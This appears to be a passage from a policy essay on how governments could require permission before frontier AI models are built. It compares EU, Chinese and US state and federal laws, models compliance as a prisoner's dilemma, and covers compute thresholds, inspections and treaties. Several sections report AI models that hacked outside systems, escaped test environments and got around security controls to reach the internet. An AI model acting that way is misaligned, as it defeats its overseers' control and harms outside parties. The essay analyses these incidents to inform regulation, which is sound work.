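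However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it could not stop an American company from training the model or using it to design the next one. If the company never offered the model in Europe, the Act might not apply at all.

Although the US federal government opposes state AI laws, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. Companies that operate in both places can therefore meet many of their duties with the same documents. But the consensus covers only procedure. The laws do not agree on how safe a model has to be, and most do not specify a required level of safety.

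### China's filing rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to file public generative AI services with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This includes ordinary chatbots. The company first carries out a safety assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then reviews the application and tests the model. In practice, the company cannot open the service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing.

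The government also sets the pass mark. Under a national standard, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should never answer.

But the standard mainly covers content, such as threats to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects and still be very good at breaking into computers. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so training a model requires no filing.

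### The laws compared

| Law | Who writes the safety standard | When duties begin | Who checks | Can the government stop the work? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer | A framework once a large company is training frontier models, and a report by release | State officials receive reports, with no required audit | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer | As in California | A new state office, with no required audit | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
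| Illinois, with audits from January 2028 | The developer | As in California | An independent auditor | No | Civil penalties |
| European Union | The developer, under general duties in the Act and subject to official review | Notice once a company expects to pass the threshold, and a safety report by release | The Commission's AI Office | It can remove a model from the EU market but cannot stop training | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
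| China | The government | Before public release | The Cyberspace Administration | It can keep a service from opening or suspend it, but the filing rules do not cover training | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### The incidents that changed the debate

In July 2026, an OpenAI model acting on its own carried out a hack involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins the same month. In November, the governor of California's office referred to dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

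Legislators reacted quickly. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could also order a shutdown or restrict a model. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

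Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He compared the situation with social media, which he thinks Congress failed to regulate.

These incidents are good evidence for checking containment before testing begins, since several happened before the model was on sale. They are weaker evidence for some of the other measures legislators now support. For example, a badly isolated test network shows that companies can make basic mistakes with models they know to be skilled at hacking, but not that a state should limit how fast AI improves. The incidents also give supporters of disclosure some of the evidence they had been waiting for.

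### California's plan for state standards

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that would replace much of SB 53's approach. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent organisations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified plan for containing and shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

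The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design more capable AI without human input. Suppose a company's AI can design and train a better successor in a month, and each successor works faster. An examiner who needs eleven weeks for a careful study, as METR did at Anthropic, would still be studying one model when the company had built two more. A cap could slow development to a pace examiners can follow. The state would have to decide what to measure, though, because engineers already use AI for much of their work, and no clear line separates AI that helps them from AI that designs models independently.

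California has passed two laws that such a system would need. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. But the recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor would have to agree to the new powers.

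Supporters of stricter rules have also tried to go directly to voters. In January, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies. A referendum would be better suited to deciding on a commission than on a particular model, since citizens can judge who should have the power to decide without understanding each training run.

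### The original FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the bill with the most detailed public history in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed it. They could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

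Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, which the Illinois auditors do not have to do. It would report at least every six months and cover models the company used only internally. The company and the government would receive each report at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. But the company would still choose the verifier, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors.

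The bill defines how safe a model has to be by comparing benefits with dangers. Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and officials value each life at $10 million, which is close to the figures that American agencies use. The expected loss is

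0.01 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $100 billion

If the model would bring $200 billion in benefits, it passes. Hansson and Steigleder would object that the people who die may not be among those who benefit. The bill also sets no upper limit on the probability of a disaster, so large enough expected benefits could justify almost any risk. Much would depend on whether the verifier believed the company's forecast of those benefits.

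Under one clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This closely resembles a prior safety requirement, but the statement has to contain only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about the planned model or its dangers. The clause gives officials no power to reject a complete statement because the project is unsafe. A company that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day.

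The duty to file also starts late, 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. A company qualifies only once it has started to train a frontier model, so a newcomer could spend up to three months on its first frontier training run, and perhaps finish it, before it had to tell the government who owned the company.

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations has a related weakness, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If better training methods let a developer build a model as dangerous as one at the threshold with a tenth of the computation, officials could not lower the threshold to cover it. Legislators could allow officials to lower the threshold as well as raise it, which would still let them spare companies whose older kinds of model had proved harmless.

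The bill's strongest power is for emergencies. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore stop a training run, but would first have to know that it was dangerous, and the bill would not require the company to submit a safety case before starting it.

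### The bills of late 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Legislators have since proposed stronger ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it oversee tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

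Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not joined the new version, but Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Like the original, it relies on independent verifiers.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If officials influence releases informally, a statute could at least limit their grounds for refusal and let rejected companies appeal. But the approval would come after training, too late to prevent a model from escaping or being stolen before release.

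Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a draft on December 2. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, which makes this the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. The government would write the safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

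The draft would also affect development more directly. CAISI, the federal testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power would restrict a training run before it started, even though the company would not need approval for each run.

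Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would advance as much in those 18 months as they once did in three years. The regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but Congress could shorten the most dangerous part of the delay by requiring companies to isolate their test networks immediately.

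Other proposals rely more on the courts. In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has drafted a bill that would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. A duty of care can apply while a company is building a model, but courts usually don't judge whether the company met it until somebody has been hurt.

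Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill. The Next Web reported on it in October 2026 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, after Politico had published the confidential text. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and most of the evidence would be in the company's hands. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one then before Congress.

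### Whether Congress should override the states

Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. Congress can set a minimum and let states require more, or it can forbid them to add anything. If a federal law required one audit a year, Illinois could require two under the first arrangement but not the second. Cambridge treated the federal guidelines on gene-splicing as a minimum in 1977.

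In July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, according to the Cato Institute. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, argued that Congress should not block state laws that protect children until it had passed protections of its own. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House still needs a court or Congress to block those laws.

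The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried a compromise. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but left them free to protect consumers and children. This version could have displaced the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

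By December, the politics had changed, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports had asked for such a floor in a letter to the Senate on September 16. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards written by the government instead of the companies.

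Companies take different positions. NYU Stern's account of the Illinois law describes a fierce lobbying campaign against it, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. But Anthropic's own federal bill would override some state laws, though the company said this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A single national rule would save companies from following fifty different ones. This is a weak argument against the present laws, because the three states require nearly the same documents and only a few very rich companies have to write them. The argument would become strong if California and other states adopted conflicting technical standards, such as incompatible tests for the same model. Congress could then override the conflicting parts and still let states keep stricter rules that companies could follow everywhere.

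### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies over new laws. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

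On December 3, officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The companies could therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would not break the law.

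The accord is also a poor form of public authorisation. The companies agreed to it with the president and his officials, without a vote in Congress, and the next president could drop it. An elected president has some authority to negotiate for the public, but voters would find it hard to hold him to account for the agreement unless they could see what the auditors were asked to check and what they found.

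### How near these rules come to permission before building

None of the enacted laws requires public authorisation before a company builds a frontier model. Elected legislators in three American states and the EU require companies to explain their precautions, but let the companies decide whether to begin training. Chinese officials can block a service from launching, but a company can train the model without their permission, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that gives those officials their power.

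California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act come closest to requiring public authorisation before a model is built. Under California's recommendations, independent testing would begin during training and apply standards written by the state. The SAFE AI Act would give a federal body power over the resources companies put into development, and government evaluators would test each model before a company used it internally. Under either proposal, a public body could influence how a model is built, but a company that met the general rules could start training without approval for its particular project.

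Congress could create most of a prior-approval system by amending the FRONTIER Act's registration clause. As written, the clause bars developers from building without filing a statement. Congress could require that statement to include a forecast of the model's abilities, a safety case for the training run and the conditions for stopping it. It would also have to give officials a deadline and the power to refuse, and apply the clause before a company's first frontier training run instead of 90 days after the run begins.

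## How a rule could bind many private developers

Even a well-drafted approval law would achieve little if each developer expected its rivals to ignore it. A company that delays its model to make it safer bears the cost, and its competitors can overtake it in the meantime.

### Why voluntary restraint is unstable

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to follow or skip a set of safety procedures. The table lists the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

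| | B complies | B skips |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A skips** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B complies with the safety procedures, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by complying and 5 by skipping them. If B skips them, A gets 0 by complying and 2 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although they would have had 4 each if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

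A government can change the outcome by punishing developers that skip the procedures. If it catches and punishes a breach with probability *d*, and the penalty is *F*, the expected penalty is

*e* = *d* × *F*

Skipping is now worth 5 − *e* against a rival that complies and 2 − *e* against one that skips. Once *e* is above 2, each developer does best by complying, whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only a quarter of breaches, the penalty has to be above 8 for the expected penalty, *e*, to be above 2.

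When *e* is between 1 and 2, complying is a developer's best choice only if its rival also complies. A fairly small penalty can then be enough to make both comply, provided each can see that the other is complying. Audits that both developers trust therefore reduce the need for large fines.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce a shared rule without a government, because each can punish another's breach later. This works poorly if one company believes it is about to gain a lead that nobody could overcome, since it would not expect later dealings in which the others could punish it.

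In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies that arranged a slowdown among themselves might break the law, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Congress could avoid this problem by imposing the same limit on every developer.

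### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the framework with a version without this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions the company will take on its own from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

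The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME*, as quoted in Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards without help. RAND had described the highest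 of its own security levels as "currently not possible".

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They say the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because an admission could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not have kept. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

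Critics had worried about this kind of exception from the start. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected that a company could break its own policy whenever it judged a competitor dangerous enough, and nobody would review that judgement.

Under the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures and Anthropic has not matched them. A conditional promise like the second can change a competitor's incentives. If A will comply only when B does, B can no longer get 5 by skipping while A complies, so it must choose between 4, when both comply, and 2, when both skip. But A must be able to see what B is doing, and a single careless competitor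 releases A from its promise. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and can rewrite them. By July, Anthropic (2026) had issued four more versions of the policy.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers cited the dropped pause commitments. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes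 Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so the statement describes it poorly in saying that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The charge that Anthropic takes part in a race it calls dangerous is harder to answer. Its rivals face the same incentives, as the statement acknowledges, so another company in its position might well have dropped the promise too.

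Competing companies can still restrain themselves. On November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January to improve security and safety. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But each company chose how long to wait and can decide when to start again.

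Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic would try only 14 days by itself. METR's study of the company took 77 days, so a similar study could be finished within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. The difference between the two periods fits the compliance game, in which a company can be much more cautious when its competitors have to be equally cautious.

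### Finding the developers

A regulator cannot enforce a rule against a company if it does not know that the company is training a model. Compute thresholds help because the largest training runs need equipment that is hard to hide. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 could manage. To complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need

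10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Belfield estimated in 2024 that developers might attempt a run 2,000 times as large by 2030. It would use about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

Legislators could require developers to register before starting a large training run. To identify developers who failed to register, they could also require cloud companies to report customers who rented a lot of computing power, and chip makers to report large sales. If a cloud company reported renting 30,000 chips to an unregistered developer for four months, officials would know which developer to question.

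A developer could try to avoid notice by renting 10,000 chips from each of three cloud companies. The reporting level therefore has to be well below the level at which the safety duties begin, and officials have to add up the reports for each customer and its subsidiaries.

A regulator would have few chip suppliers to watch. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each type of internationally controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. He suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of these chips only if they accept oversight. This would give a regulator some power before training begins, while developers still need the chips.

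### Detecting a breach

Officials know from registration where to look, but a registered company may still break the rules. Belfield proposes regular reports on how heavily data centres use their chips, backed by inspections. In one scheme, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy, but nothing about the company's data or methods.

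How often inspectors visit matters a great deal. If they arrive at random, on average once every 200 days, the chance that they visit during a 100-day training run is

1 − e^(−100/200) ≈ 39%

If visits come every 50 days on average, the chance is 86%. Assuming a visit always exposes a breach, this reduces the penalty needed to make compliance the best choice in the two-developer game from about 5.1 to 2.3.

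Employees are more likely than inspectors visiting a data centre to know that a manager ignored a test result. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The posts drew attention to the race between the companies, but a regulator would have needed a report of a specific breach to open a case.

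Warnings that stay inside a company can be easy to dismiss. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If employees could take such warnings to a regulator, someone without a stake in the company's schedule would have to consider them.

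Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal, and probably money as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a large penalty. Even 30% of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, which a senior AI researcher could lose in a year or less by leaving the industry. Small fines therefore also make whistleblower rewards less effective.

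Companies are often the first to learn of an incident, but they may hide it if every report leads to a fine. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly be lenient about honest mistakes that a company reports promptly, and punish concealment much more heavily. The leniency should not cover a company that deliberately skipped a required test.

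### Making a breach cost more than it gains

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, and 100 such fines equal about 13 hours. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover equals about 11 days of revenue.

A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a two-month review would earn a developer $1 billion, and the regulator punishes half of all breaches, the fine has to be more than $2 billion. A start-up might be unable to pay that much, so fines, like liability, are a weaker deterrent for companies with few assets.

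An order can take away the advantage a developer gains by breaking the rule. If a developer gains two months by skipping a review, the regulator could forbid it to use the model until it had completed the review and waited at least another two months. In the game, this reduces the payoff of 5 that a developer gets by skipping when its rival complies. It also works on a company that has little money but hopes to win the race. But officials have to discover the breach before the company benefits from the model, and an order cannot undo a theft or an escape that has already happened.

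Revoking a company's licence is a severe penalty, and developers may doubt that a government would impose it, because doing so would also hurt any hospitals and public agencies that relied on the company's models. A regulator could more believably threaten to suspend permission for new training runs while letting customers keep using existing models.

Legislators could also make executives personally responsible. Since 2002, American executives who wilfully certify false financial reports have faced up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could require the executive who approves a training run to certify that the safety case is accurate and that the company has met the conditions for starting. The person who certifies should have the power to stop the run, because otherwise a company could appoint a safety officer without that power to take the blame. In 1975, the US Supreme Court upheld the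 conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so.

These penalties should apply even when the model turns out to be harmless, just as a driver who runs a red light has broken the law whether or not another car was coming.

### Pressure from the market and from other companies

Some people think companies can enforce good practice without a regulator. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. But he admits that the strategy works best for the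 leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that competitors copy the speed as well as the safety practices, so the strategy is not worthwhile if even the best practices are inadequate.

Customers have good reason to avoid a model that deletes their files or cheats on their tasks, but less reason to care whether the developer put strangers at risk while training it. Insurers may also overlook the largest dangers, because their policies limit how much they have to pay.

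Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, though this is weak evidence because it covers one morning and investors may have been reacting to other news. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. The companies chose both delays, and shareholders might be less patient with a long delay that let a competitor take the lead.

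Public ratings also put pressure on companies, with mixed results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth in an earlier edition, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. It gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

The American nuclear industry has gone furthest in making companies police one another. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies running the country's commercial reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspects and rates each plant. The chief executives see the ratings of one another's plants, and the industry's shared insurer considers them when setting premiums.

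The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works partly because the government backs it with the power to shut plants down. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its two top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the case in his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. He chose the title because an accident at one plant could have ruined every company in the industry.

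AI companies have some of this shared interest, since the hacking incidents of 2026 led to bills that would restrict all of them. But they lack several conditions that helped INPO. In 1979, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could share lessons without helping a competitor, while AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO could count on every operator joining because nobody could run a commercial reactor without a licence from the NRC, but an AI company can stay out of an industry body and keep training models. Nuclear engineers also knew from long experience what a well-run plant looked like, whereas AI researchers have no settled method for showing that a very capable model is safe.

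An AI institute could still share information about incidents and send engineers to inspect other companies' test networks. It would be more effective once governments had created a regulator that could shut down a careless company's project. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so an AI institute that did the same would need separate public audits.

### How development could escape the rule

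A compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^25 after two years and 1.6 × 10^24 after four. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities at much lower cost.

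A regulator can lower the threshold, but it then has to monitor more companies and will cover more harmless projects. Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 that governments ban training above 10^24 operations outside a single international project. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and it would now prohibit many models that companies already sell.

Even a threshold that becomes outdated gives society some time. If a dangerous ability first appears in a very large model, officials may have a few years to prepare before small groups can reproduce it. For example, they could require laboratories that make DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences.

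A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its files openly, so the model has to be checked before release, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. Mistral, which releases its models openly, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that it is also risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". That is a good reason for a public body to set the standard, but not a reason to check openly released models less. Many small open models are harmless, and a rule based on dangerous abilities could exempt them.

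Developers could also avoid a local rule by moving. When Cambridge extended its gene-splicing rules to private companies, it could bind only those that worked in the city. National governments have more ways to bind a developer, but each of those ways has a gap.

| What the rule applies to | Whom it reaches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the country | Anyone who trains a model there | Rent computing power abroad |
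| Companies based in the country | Those companies' training anywhere in the world | Move the company or start a new one abroad |
| Sales in the country | Foreign developers that want its customers | Sell elsewhere, or use the model only internally |
| Exports of advanced chips | Foreign buyers that need those chips | Stockpile or smuggle chips, or use domestic ones |

A law that used all four links to the country would be much harder to escape than one that relied on a single link. Moving abroad is also expensive for a company that needs tens of thousands of chips, several hundred specialists and a large supply of electricity.

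A government can also build AI itself, or exempt a company that works for its armed forces. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Officials may be reluctant to stop a supplier that their soldiers depend on. Miotti and Wasil would put the most advanced research in a single international body, and Belfield describes a joint project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. Either would reduce the number of competitors. But the Department of Energy regulated its own nuclear research badly, which suggests that a state project needs an outside safety regulator at least as much as a company does.

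### An international inspectorate

Several proposals borrow from the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would check whether each country properly regulates its frontier developers. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Governments would first number each chip and keep a register of owners, then randomly check that the chips were at their registered locations.

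Miotti and Wasil would go further, with an international body that would regulate training above one compute threshold and forbid anyone but itself to train above a higher one. The body could also halt AI development in an emergency, and would hold regular drills to measure how long it takes to stop a training run.

Inspectors could verify physical facts most easily. They could count the chips in a data centre, check the total against the register and measure the building's electricity use. Suppose a country declares that a centre with 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier spent 100 days doing a single training run of 10^26 operations and answering customers' questions. The chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, so inspectors could rule out a secret run of 10^27 operations there. They would need usage records to tell whether the remaining capacity had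 served customers or trained a second model.

Checking whether a developer had made its model safe would be much harder than measuring the chips and electricity it used. Two training runs can use the same amount of both even if one includes far better precautions. A treaty could begin with limits on computation and minimum security rules, then add standards for the models themselves as testing improves.

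In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting Iraq's declared sites. After inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, the agency drew up an agreement that gives it more power to look for undeclared sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a nuclear weapon. An AI treaty would probably have holdouts too, but it could still be worth having if the countries that make AI chips joined, because holdouts would then have trouble training the largest models.

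### The objection from rivalry with China

Axios reports that many people in American AI companies and government fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If an American rule made only American companies wait, the least accountable developers might build the most powerful systems.

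The objection is stronger against a long halt than against a safety check. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, Chinese developers never slow down, and each new American model requires a review that adds two months. The lead would disappear after four models. If the American developers did most of the safety work alongside their other work, so that each review added only two weeks, the lead would last about 17 models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei considers the American advantage large enough for reasonable precautions and would protect it through tighter controls on chips.

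Some precautions, such as protecting a model from Chinese spies, also help to keep the lead over China. A national law would also ease competition between American developers. Anthropic's chief rival is OpenAI, and Congress can bind both without any other government's agreement.

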